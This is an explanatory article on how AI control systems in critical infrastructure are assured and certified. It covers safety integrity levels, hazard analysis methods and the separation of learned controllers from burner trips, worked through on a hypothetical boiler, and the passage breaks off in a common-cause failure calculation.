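# Assurance and certification of AI control systems in critical infrastructure

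## Control systems, safety functions and what a certificate covers

Assurance of an AI control system means showing that the system is safe enough to run physical processes in places such as power stations, waterworks and heating plants. Certification is narrower, and means that a body states in writing that a product, a way of working or an installation conforms to a standard. Both draw on functional safety, a branch of engineering that developed around hardware and later around programmed computers, well before trained models were used for control. Its methods assume that somebody wrote down in advance what the control program should do. Much of the difficulty with learned programs arises because this description does not exist or is incomplete.

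### From sensor to valve

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction. The process responds and the sensor measures again. Loops can nest, with a slower loop supplying the set point of a faster one.

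A hypothetical heating plant has a boiler whose pressure must not exceed 20 bar. A pressure sensor feeds a controller, which opens or closes the fuel valve to set the firing rate, the rate at which the burner burns fuel. Above that loop, the owners have installed a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules that engineers wrote. It adjusts the firing rate to save fuel. The boiler also has a burner trip, which cuts off the fuel when the pressure climbs too high, and a relief valve, which releases steam if the pressure still rises.

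The fast loop on such a boiler would normally run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores and executes the engineers' instructions. A site with many loops, such as a refinery or a power station, often has a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates the local controllers and sends them their set points. Operators of pipelines, grids and water networks, whose equipment is spread over a region, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre gathers readings from remote sites and sends commands back.

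The Purdue model arranges all this equipment in levels, from the devices that touch the process up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US infrastructure-security agency, issued with cyber agencies from six other countries, gives typical uses of AI for each level.

| Purdue level | Equipment | AI at that level |
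|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Little or none; the readings serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
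| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Large language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Most of these uses inform a person or analyse data, but the hypothetical learned controller's output changes the fire under the boiler without human intervention. The controller belongs at level 2 because it supervises a single process and sends its output to the PLC below.

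### Control and protection

Normal control keeps a process close to its set point, where it runs cheaply and well. Protection stops the process when it becomes dangerous, even if that means losing heat or production. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides protective devices into trips and interlocks. A trip detects that the process has passed a limit and brings the equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or contained. It should not reset itself without good justification. An interlock blocks any action by an operator or the control system that might start a hazard, and releases once the action is no longer hazardous.

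In process plants the protection system is usually a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, so that a fault in normal control could not disable it. NIST notes that some newer products combine the two, although the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. On the invented boiler, the burner trip is a safety instrumented function, while the relief valve is a mechanical device with no software.

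IEC 61508, the general international standard on functional safety, defines it as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopts this definition. In the same vocabulary, a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for a *specific* hazardous event. For example, a burner trip that responds only to high pressure does not protect a boiler that is running out of water, so low water needs its own safety function.

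### Probability of failure on demand

A protection system is on standby most of the time, and an event that requires it to act is called a demand. Engineers usually measure its quality by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when a demand occurs. HSE applies this measure where demands come no more than once a year. For functions that operate more often or continuously, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

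IEC 61508 sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry group that promotes the standard, gives the bands for functions that act on demand:

| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
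| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. A trip with a PFD of 0.005 stops, on average, 199 out of 200 dangerous events, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

For a single device the calculation is short. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until someone tests the device, and T the time between tests. A fault can arise at any moment in the interval, so on average it lies hidden for half of it, and if repairs are quick

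PFD ≈ λ × T / 2.

The association's example uses a shut-off valve assembly with 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. Testing it every year (8,760 hours) gives a PFD of about 0.009, just inside the SIL 2 band. Testing the same assembly every five years gives a PFD of about 0.046, which is SIL 1.

A second valve helps less than it would if the two valves failed independently. Independent valves would both be out of action on roughly one demand in 10,000. The association's figure for the pair is about one in 950, because its calculation assumes that a tenth of the dangerous faults disable both valves together. These are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections, and they account for about nine-tenths of the pair's PFD.

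The complete function in the example has three pressure transmitters, a logic solver (the computer that decides whether to trip) and the two valves. Its PFD is 0.00129, a risk reduction of 777. The valves account for about 81% of this PFD, the transmitters for 18% and the logic solver for less than 0.2%. More cautious assumptions about common-cause failures lower the risk reduction to 717, and an allowance for faults that the yearly test fails to reveal lowers it to 295. The function stays in the SIL 2 band throughout but loses most of its margin, for reasons unrelated to the logic solver.

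People can also be part of a safety function. When an operator has to respond to an alarm, HSE typically assumes the operator will fail on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

### Assurance, certification and permission

People use the word "certified" for several claims that rest on different evidence. Assurance means the grounds for confidence: test results, failure calculations, operating records and the argument that connects them. A plant's own engineers can produce it without outside involvement. Certification adds a certification body's statement that a named object conforms to a named standard. Permission to operate comes from a regulator and applies to a particular plant in a particular place. It is sometimes a licence and sometimes only the absence of an order to stop.

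A certificate can cover a component, such as a PLC or a pressure transmitter, or a management system, meaning the way a company specifies, checks and changes its safety equipment. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the British CASS scheme has separate assessment templates for functional safety management and for software. A regulator has to look at the installed plant. In its guidance on control systems, written to accompany the assessment of safety reports from major-hazard sites, HSE treats the power supplies and compressed air that a safety function relies on as part of the safety-related system.

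People sometimes wrongly read a certificate for one object as a claim about another. Manufacturers quote SILs for single devices, and test bodies certify them. HSE accepts these figures as useful but still expects the operator to confirm that the whole function reaches its required level. Similarly, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British notice of the draft third edition of IEC 61508, says that engineers may apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that part gets no final SIL statement. As the valve figures show, a trip with an excellent logic solver still performs poorly if its valve is neglected.

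In the hypothetical boiler example, a certificate for the PLC would not cover the learned controller that sends it inputs or the boiler house around it. Anyone relying on a certificate for the learned controller would need to know which version the assessors examined.

### Why learned control is harder to certify

Written control logic suits certification because a reviewer can check each line against a requirement. The rule "If the pressure passes the trip limit, close the fuel valve" could serve almost unchanged as a specification, a program and a test case. Such software does not wear out. It fails because of a mistake in its design, and the failure will recur in the same circumstances until someone changes the design. Functional safety engineers call this a systematic failure. The PFD formula above does not cover it, since there is no λ for a design mistake, so engineers rely instead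 on disciplined specification, review and testing. ISO/IEC explains that functions that use machine learning are typically developed differently, with data replacing much of the specification.

A *fixed learned controller*, whose parameters stop changing before it goes into service, is the mildest case. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, notes that a neural network can return the same output every time it receives the same input. Engineers can therefore repeat a test, but they have no complete specification to test against. An instruction such as "save fuel without upsetting the pressure" does not specify what the controller should do when a feedwater pump fails in a cold snap, and the training data do not either if they contain no such event. Testing cannot cover every combination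 of inputs. Engineers also cannot easily isolate one piece of behaviour, so retraining that corrects one response may disturb others. The plant can also change while the controller stays fixed. A new burner or a different fuel can take the plant outside the conditions the controller was trained on, a problem known as model drift.

Expectations of reliability also differ between general AI work and safety engineering. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast the 99% accuracy considered excellent in general AI work with the requirement for the most critical safety systems, which are allowed about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of operation. The boiler does not need a standard that strict, but a controller that acts once a minute and is right 99% of the time still makes about fourteen errors a day. Most of those errors will be harmless, but the accuracy figure does not help identify the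 ones that are not.

A *controller that keeps learning* in service gives an assessor no stable object to certify, because every update moves its behaviour further from what the engineers tested. Ordinary days also far outnumber emergencies, and ISO/IEC warns that continued learning may overemphasize common data and neglect extreme but critical conditions. A boiler controller, for example, could use fuel more efficiently over a winter while getting steadily worse at handling a critical cold start.

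An *AI agent*, usually built on a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The boiler's learned controller has one output, a firing rate, whose range engineers can chart. An agent with access to the operators' software might change a set point, silence an alarm or rewrite a maintenance schedule, in an order that nobody listed beforehand. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same request may produce different answers. Their failures are also hard to spot. A broken sensor often gives an absurd reading, but a language model can make up a plausible one, along with a sensible-sounding reason for acting on it. CISA advises that operators almost certainly should not let such models make safety decisions in OT.

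### The AI or the boundaries around it

How much this matters depends on the AI's effect on safety functions, which ISO/IEC grades by usage level. At level A1, the AI can make decisions inside a safety-related system. At level D, designers have segregated the AI well enough that it has no effect on the safety function. The hypothetical boiler is at level C because its learned controller is not part of the burner trip but can change how often the trip has to act. The controller might save fuel by running the boiler closer to 20 bar. If that produces ten times as many demands on the trip and the trip's PFD stays the same, the trip will fail ten times as often, but its certificate will remain valid.

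One option is to leave the AI uncertified and focus on its boundaries, meaning any limits that people or equipment enforce from outside it, such as separation, restricted permissions, monitors and required human approval. Conventional trips and relief valves fit the existing standards, and assessors can evaluate them without having to explain a neural network. The drawback is that the AI can be credited with little risk reduction. For a control system that is not safety-related, HSE allows no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, about eleven years, so the protection has to provide the rest of the risk reduction. Critics also dispute that boundaries can catch every hazard.

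The standards have given little support for certifying the AI itself. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, read the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as recommending against AI at SIL 2 and above, on grounds that include predictability and testable design. The third edition, whose voting closed in November 2026, is more open to AI. Its draft scope covers AI software that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, and a further class if it also meets a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A third class of AI software remains outside the scope, though the hardware that runs it may carry a SIL. According to BSI's summary, the new specification covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. Whoever signs for the boiler must therefore decide whether the signature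 covers the learned controller, the boundaries around it, or both.

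## Setting the required level of safety for an AI function

Before anyone can approve a learned controller, someone has to decide how safe the controller and the equipment around it need to be. Process engineers start by listing the ways the plant could hurt someone. They estimate how often each would happen without protection, compare that with a rate the owner and the regulator can tolerate, and assign the difference to protective equipment. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the same order for IEC 61511, in which engineers assess hazards and risks, allocate safety functions to layers of protection, and then write the requirements for the safety instrumented system. An AI function that is part of normal control is treated as a possible source of demands on the protective equipment, and it can change the result of this analysis a great deal even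 when it has no fault.

### Finding the hazards

The usual starting point in a process plant is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed from the 1960s. A team that knows the plant divides the drawings into short sections and states what each section should do. It then combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each sensible combination is a deviation, for which the team records the credible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action.

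On the invented boiler, the team could treat the learned controller's firing-rate command as one of the parameters:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Command exceeds what the steam load needs | Pressure sensor reads low; weather unlike the training data | Pressure climbs until the burner trip acts |
| No | Commands stop arriving | Network fault, software crash | The PLC holds the last value while the load changes |
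| Late | Command follows the load after a delay | Slow computation | Pressure overshoots |
| Other than | Command swings up and down | Controller reacts to its own earlier corrections | Burner wear, repeated trips |

The first, third and fourth columns are ordinary engineering, but the word "deviation" is a problem because it presupposes a stated intention. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that a trained model may implement only high-level requirements directly, which makes it harder to define a failure. Adelard therefore wants researchers to compile a catalogue of typical AI faults and matching guidewords. In the meantime, a HAZOP team can apply the old guidewords to the AI's output, but has no agreed list of what might go wrong inside the model.

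System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of deviations. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and which feedback returns. For every command, they look for four kinds of *unsafe control actions*: not giving a command that is needed for safety; giving one that creates a hazard; giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order; and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could occur.

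This can expose accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose the hypothetical controller has learned that the boiler burns least fuel close to the trip pressure. A hospital on the heating network then shuts off a large load. The sensor reads correctly, the fuel valve moves as commanded and the controller optimizes for the goal its developers set, yet the pressure rises faster than the fire can die down. The unsafe control action is "continues a high firing rate while steam demand is falling and the pressure margin is small". Its causes might include training data with few sudden load drops, a training objective that rewarded fuel savings but not pressure margin, or a pressure reading averaged over too long a period. The diagram should also include the operators, who might leave the controller in charge for too long if their screen does not show how small the margin has become.

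The engineers derive a constraint from each unsafe action, for instance that the controller must keep a minimum margin whenever a large customer could disconnect. However, STPA does not provide the frequency that someone buying a protective trip needs.

### From a hazard to a target

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) gives the required level of safety as a number. It examines one scenario at a time, with one cause and one consequence, and starts from how often the cause occurs. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer of protection. A layer counts only if it works independently of the initiating cause and of every other layer, so if the learned controller caused the scenario, its ability to turn down the fire does not count.

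For rupture of the invented boiler the formula is

rupture rate = demand rate × PFD of burner trip × PFD of relief valve.

Suppose that the tolerable rate is 2 ruptures in 100,000 years, or 0.00002 a year, and that the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. The burner trip has to make up the rest:

required PFD of trip = 0.00002 / (demand rate × 0.01).

| Boiler control | Demands a year | Required PFD of trip | Risk reduction factor | SIL |
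|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Learned | 1 | 0.002 | 500 | 2 |

The learned controller raises the safety integrity level required of the trip by one, even though the trip itself is unchanged. If the owners installed the controller and kept a trip with a PFD of 0.02, the boiler would rupture at an expected rate of once in 5,000 years, ten times the tolerable rate.

A trip function can also fall within the required SIL band and still miss its risk reduction target. In The 61508 Association's worked example, more cautious assumptions cut the trip function's risk reduction factor from 777 to 295, but it stayed in the SIL 2 band. If fitted to the boiler, which needs a factor of 500, the function would meet the target at 777 but miss it at 295, with about 3.4 ruptures in 100,000 years. A specification for the trip should therefore state the required PFD as well as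 the SIL.

One demand a year is also the most HSE accepts for a PFD calculation. If the controller caused three or four, the engineers would have to specify the trip by its dangerous failures per hour, because a demand would often arrive before the yearly test could reveal a hidden fault. The owners might do better to keep the simpler trip and reduce the demands, for example by capping the firing rate or requiring a wider pressure margin.

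### The floor under claims for ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits how reliable a LOPA can assume a control system to be. If engineers did not build the system to the safety standard, analysts may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the same limit that HSE applies. A LOPA allows a weaker trip when there are fewer demands on it, so without this limit a supplier could argue that its controller makes the trip almost unnecessary. The limit remains in force because IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current set of IEC 61511 documents, still contains the 2016 main part with its 2017 amendment.

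The floor of one failure in 100,000 hours is equivalent to 0.088 a year. The 0.1 demands a year assumed for conventional control is just above this, so almost no further credit is available. Suppose the supplier of the learned controller claimed one pressure excursion in 50 years, or 0.02 demands a year. If this claim were accepted, the trip would need a PFD of only 0.1, which is too weak to qualify for SIL 1. With the floor applied, the required PFD is 0.023, so the boiler still needs a SIL 1 trip. IEC 61511 also limits the credit for ordinary control to a tenfold risk reduction when engineers count it as a layer of protection.

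The floor usefully limits how low a failure rate an engineer can claim, but it does not make 0.088 a year a fair estimate for a learned controller, whose true rate could be far higher. The limit also concerns only dangerous failures. The hospital scenario involved no such failure, and demands of that kind have to go into the calculation as well. An engineer who enters 0.1 for a learned controller because the figure has long served for conventional loops is assuming that the learned controller performs as well as they do, which still has to be shown.

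### Grading the AI when nobody knows the frequency

A newly trained controller has no failure records, whereas a pressure transmitter has decades of them, and demonstrating a low failure rate takes a great deal of fault-free operation. Adelard therefore leaves frequency out of its grading. It doubts that anyone can easily quantify the likelihood of an *out-of-distribution failure*, in which the AI meets conditions unlike those in its training data. That likelihood may also change over time, for instance when engineers retrain the model on operational data.

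Its first table grades an AI by its autonomy.

| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the plant | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative risk | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These grades are relative, and Adelard warns that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators during a critical operation. For the same reason, Adelard says that human supervision can limit the risk, by restricting the AI's authority or cross-checking its output, but doesn't assume that it will. It recommends that the nuclear industry develop and try out its methods on systems with no more than limited control before turning to full autonomy.

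The second table combines the consequence of the AI's failures with how easily someone or something can detect them.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Detectable failures are those that a conventional monitor catches easily or that a person would find obvious, at the time or soon afterwards. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they begin to harm other parts of the plant. Adelard does not allow an assessor to assume that an operator will step in, because some failures will look normal to the operator too.

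Placing an AI in the left-hand column, as having no impact on the safety functions, requires a concrete argument that it cannot interfere with them. It may not be possible to make that argument before a full hazard analysis of the plant exists. Indirect effects also matter, because a non-safety AI that fails often or raises many false alarms can strain other systems and the operators.

The hypothetical boiler controller has limited control, so its grade in the first table is medium. In the second table, its impact is arguably minor because a conventional trip backs it up. Its grade there is low if its errors cause visible pressure swings, but medium if it moves the boiler towards the trip point over several weeks through commands that each look reasonable. Adding a monitor that tracks the pressure margin could bring the grade back down to low. The grade therefore depends on the controller's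 setting, including its monitors, and can change even if the controller stays the same.

Adelard's grades do not account for demand frequency, which limits their use. The rise from 0.1 demands a year to 1, which moved the burner trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2, changes neither grade. The tables help decide how much evidence to require about the AI and its monitors, but they cannot replace the calculation for the trip. A sensible approach to that calculation is to assume a pessimistic demand rate and then count the trips, since demands on the boiler, unlike ruptures, can be observed.

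Adelard also lists factors that neither table captures, including how well the plant can recover from a failure, how much incorrect output it can tolerate, and whether operators come to rely on the AI so heavily that they lose track of what the plant is doing. It sorts possible deployments into four categories, largely by how well the surrounding system can constrain the AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

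IEC 61508 defines the SILs but gives little help in applying them to a trained model. Sovrano and Masetti read its 2010 edition, which is still current, as recommending against AI at SIL 2 and above. Its techniques also assume software whose internal workings can be analysed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, was meant to fill some of the gap. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in control of equipment that non-AI safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It divides these further into six usage levels.

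| Usage level | Role of the AI | Invented example at the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system; automated decisions possible | A neural network decides when to trip the burner |
| A2 | In a safety-related system; no automated decisions | A model looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A model drafts the trip logic |
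| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | A model helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The learned controller changes the number of demands |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An isolated program forecasts fuel prices |

Level B may end up with the most applications. Myklebust and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could retrieve earlier hazard analyses for consistency, point out conflicting assumptions and help classify equipment failures. They expect AI to be used inside a safety instrumented function only rarely. This use would require work that existing functional safety standards do not cover, such as a separate analysis of the hazards the AI introduces, preparation of training data and continued checks for drift.

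The scheme's other axis is the technology class, which depends on whether anyone knows how to show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. In class II, existing standards leave gaps that developers can identify additional methods to close. In class III, no such methods are known. One product can span several classes. According to ISO/IEC, the software libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the trained network on top is more likely class II or III.

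Combining the two axes gives the same result at every level from A1 to C: class I software can follow existing standards, class II software needs a suitable set of extra requirements, and class III software had no recognized route when the report came out. The class does not matter at level D, which is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

For class II, developers must set their own acceptance criteria. TR 5469 splits an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from the data, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that address them and decide what result would be good enough, such as a limit on the estimated uncertainty of an output. They must then make an overall argument that reconciles these criteria with a general test of acceptable risk, for example that the risk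 is as low as reasonably practicable. This procedure does not convert a class or a usage level into a SIL.

The hypothetical learned controller sits at level C. If it is a deep network that nobody can analyse, it may well fall into class III, which has no recognized route to approval under this scheme, even though the burner trip is conventional. LOPA is more permissive because it treats the same controller as a cause of demands on the trip and requires only a defensible figure for how many it causes. The disagreement has limited legal force because TR 5469 contains only guidance, but an assessor could reasonably cite the report. The owners could then use a simpler model, find enough additional evidence to justify class II, or confine the controller so tightly that it no longer affects the trip, which would probably lose much of the fuel saving.

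### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

Ladkin (2024) makes a more basic criticism in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. He argues that TR 5469 describes AI as an oracle, meaning a model that holds knowledge about some subject and that a conventional algorithm queries to produce, say, a prediction. He compares this with adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight control system, partly so that the pilot could fly with normal commands after some of the control surfaces had stopped working.

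In such a system the neural network is part of the controller and outputs commands to actuators. The commands change the aircraft's motion, sensors measure the new motion, and that measurement becomes the controller's next input. No part of this system corresponds to an ordinary algorithm consulting a store of knowledge. Ladkin objects in particular to the idea that engineers can often check the algorithm by the existing methods of IEC 61508, since in adaptive control that part contains the AI and a wrong command from it may cause harm. He concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers. In his view, an assessor would need to know whether the controller is accurate for all inputs in its operational envelope.

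Part of this objection does not fit the published report. Ladkin quotes passages that divide AI into an algorithm and a model, whereas the published report divides it into a model and its parameters. He refers to "the draft TR", so he may have worked from an earlier version. The published report places the learned knowledge in the parameters and says that these may be too complex for anyone to understand or verify, which describes a neural controller reasonably well. A later chapter deals with control directly and says that simple limits on an AI's output are usually unsuitable where the plant responds with a delay.

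His point about feedback is stronger. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note that its three-stage diagram leaves out feedback, which arises when an AI is part of a continuing cycle of decisions or when its outputs alter the physical world. Both apply to the hypothetical boiler controller. A slightly high firing rate now raises the pressure the controller reads a minute later, and a series of individually acceptable commands can end in a trip. Deriving acceptance criteria stage by stage, as one might for image classification software, could miss this. STPA is a useful supplement because its analysts draw the control loop before they look for faults.

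### The successor documents

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which unlike its predecessor will contain requirements. According to BSI, it was proposed because the general functional safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A joint group of specialists from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry from the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 worked examples. All three parts cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

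The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. National committees voted on a draft in the spring of 2025, and the final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the edition as expected to be available in early 2027. It will not have a chapter on neural networks. The summary of changes to Part 1, the general requirements, mentions AI only as a clarification of scope, under the name "software technology class". The ten changes that IEC lists for Part 3, on software, do not mention AI, although new requirements for offline support tools could affect AI that engineers use at level B.

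The detailed rules for trained models will therefore have to come from TS 22440. If the final IEC 61508 keeps the draft's condition that class II software must also meet TS 22440, a plant that wants to use such software in a safety function will need both documents, and a supplier's certificate to the new IEC 61508 alone will not cover the trained model.

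## Separating the AI from the protection system

The boiler calculation assumed that the burner trip and the relief valve work independently of each other and of whatever causes the demand. A drawing with control and protection in separate boxes shows what the designers intended, but the owners have to prove that the two are separate in the boiler house.

The claim that the AI control system is separate from the protection system has two parts. *Independence* means that the two systems do not fail from the same cause. *Non-interference* means that nothing the control system does, even when faulty or taken over by an attacker, can stop the protection system from acting. Even if both hold, the hypothetical learned controller still indirectly affects how often the trip has to act.

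### What has to be separate

| Item | How sharing it could defeat the invented burner trip | Separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One transmitter reads low, so the controller adds fuel and the trip sees no danger | The trip has its own transmitter and its own connection to the boiler |
| Logic | A crash or overload stops both programs | The trip has its own logic solver |
| Valves | The only fuel valve sticks open | The trip closes a second valve in the same fuel line |
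| Power supply | The trip loses power while the burner keeps firing | Separate supply, or a valve that closes when power fails |
| Network | Heavy traffic delays the trip's signals, or a false message alters them | Separate network or direct wiring |
| Engineering workstation | One computer can load new programs into both systems | A workstation that connects only to the safety network |
| Maintenance staff | One technician makes the same calibration mistake twice | Different people, or a second person's check |
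| Suppliers | Both products contain the same design error | Different makers, or evidence that the designs differ |

Complete separation is expensive, and the rules do not always require it. Norway's petroleum regulations, for example, call for "sufficient independence" between safety barriers, which leaves the operator to argue what counts as sufficient.

Industry is moving towards more sharing between control and safety systems. Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, describe four designs. In an air-gapped design, control and safety have separate controllers and networks with no link between them. An interfaced design adds a simple data connection between the controllers. An integrated design keeps the controllers separate but puts them on one network, sometimes with one engineering workstation. In a common design, one logic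 solver does both jobs. Air-gapped and interfaced designs are in decline because plants want the data and because products from different makers are hard to connect. A learned controller gives plants another reason to share, since the trip's readings are useful training data.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems, gives engineers a way to make these separations. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. Engineers first identify the system's perimeter and every access point. They then assess the worst consequences of an intrusion, divide the system into zones and conduits, and set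 a target security level for each. A security level describes resistance to attackers and cannot be converted into a safety integrity level (SIL).

According to *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which applies the zoning scheme to railway signalling, every object, including software and human administrators, belongs to exactly one zone. An AI agent with accounts in both the control zone and the safety zone would break that rule, however well the cables were separated.

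ENISA's *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (2022), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts safety-related assets in zones of their own. If someone places another asset in one of these zones, the whole zone still counts as safety-related. So if the boiler's owners connected the learned controller to the trip's network to save on cabling, they would have to treat the controller as safety-related too.

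ENISA also recommends a matrix of permitted data flows, with direct traffic generally allowed only between zones of equal or neighbouring criticality. For the invented boiler it might look like this:

| | Control zone (PLC) | AI zone (learned controller) | Office network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety zone (burner trip) | Read-only, outwards | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Control zone (PLC) | | Both directions, restricted | Prohibited |
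| AI zone (learned controller) | | | Read-only, outwards |

The learned controller can still receive the trip's pressure reading, but only as a copy that the control zone passes on.

An assessor has to read the firewall rules themselves, because the matrix does not determine what the firewall does. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues that conduits in particular need more detailed discussion of their architecture and implementation. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) adds that a security level expresses a zone's target and does not by itself determine a rule. Two plants with identical zone drawings could therefore have quite different traffic.

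### Sending data out of the plant

The strictest conduit is a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on the plant side and a light detector on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. A firewall can also enforce one-way traffic, but someone can misconfigure or change its rules. The receiver on a diode link cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to number or repeat its messages. Nobody can repair plant equipment remotely through the diode, either.

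In a pull design, the AI logs in to a plant database whenever it needs readings, which requires a standing account and a connection into the plant. In a push design, a program inside the plant sends selected readings to an outside server, where the AI reads them. CISA prefers push designs, or brokered designs in which an intermediary passes the data on, so that the AI does not become a persistent attack path into the plant. It suggests sending only the features or summaries the AI needs. For data bound for business networks, it recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas with a record of what passed through.

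An ordinary network connection carries replies even when the plant opens it to push data out, and a malicious reply might do damage by exploiting a flaw in the sending program. To rule that out, the owners need a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

### When the AI has to send commands back

An AI that forecasts maintenance needs only data sent out of the control network. The hypothetical learned controller also needs an inbound connection, because its firing-rate command has to reach the PLC.

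The owners could install the model inside the plant, in its own zone next to the PLC. Its commands would then never cross the plant's outer boundary or depend on an internet connection. New versions would still have to come from the supplier, so the update path would become the conduit that most needs protection.

Alternatively, the supplier could host the controller and send commands through a narrow inbound conduit. A broker in the demilitarized zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the outside, would accept one number per message and check each message's sender, format and age. The PLC would collect the number from the broker, so the AI would need no account on the PLC. If fresh messages stopped arriving, the PLC would return to its conventional set point. Limits on the number's value are a separate safeguard. Two diodes facing opposite ways form a two-way link, and an assessor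 should treat them as such.

CISA advises caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. It wants new connections such as remote access to pass through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host (a guarded computer that relays remote sessions). It also warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of some plants, which makes the hosted design less suitable for fast processes.

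The safety zone should look the same in either design. The trip reads its own transmitter, closes its own valve, and accepts no input from the AI. Where critical systems must exchange a signal, NCSC Ireland's *Securing Operational Technology* suggests considering hard-wired connections. A wire that carries a single on/off signal cannot deliver a new program. This separation becomes harder to maintain when someone later asks for the AI to reset the trip after a false alarm or suspend it during start-up. Granting either request would create a command path into the safety zone, and the owners could no longer rely on the original evidence to claim non-interference.

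### Calculating common-cause failure

Suppose two protections each have a PFD of 0.01, which would give the pair a PFD of 0.0001 if they failed independently. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into an independent part and a shared part. The shared fraction is β. If β is 10%, each protection has an independent PFD of 0.009 and the two have a shared PFD of 0.001, so

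PFD of the pair ≈ 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108.

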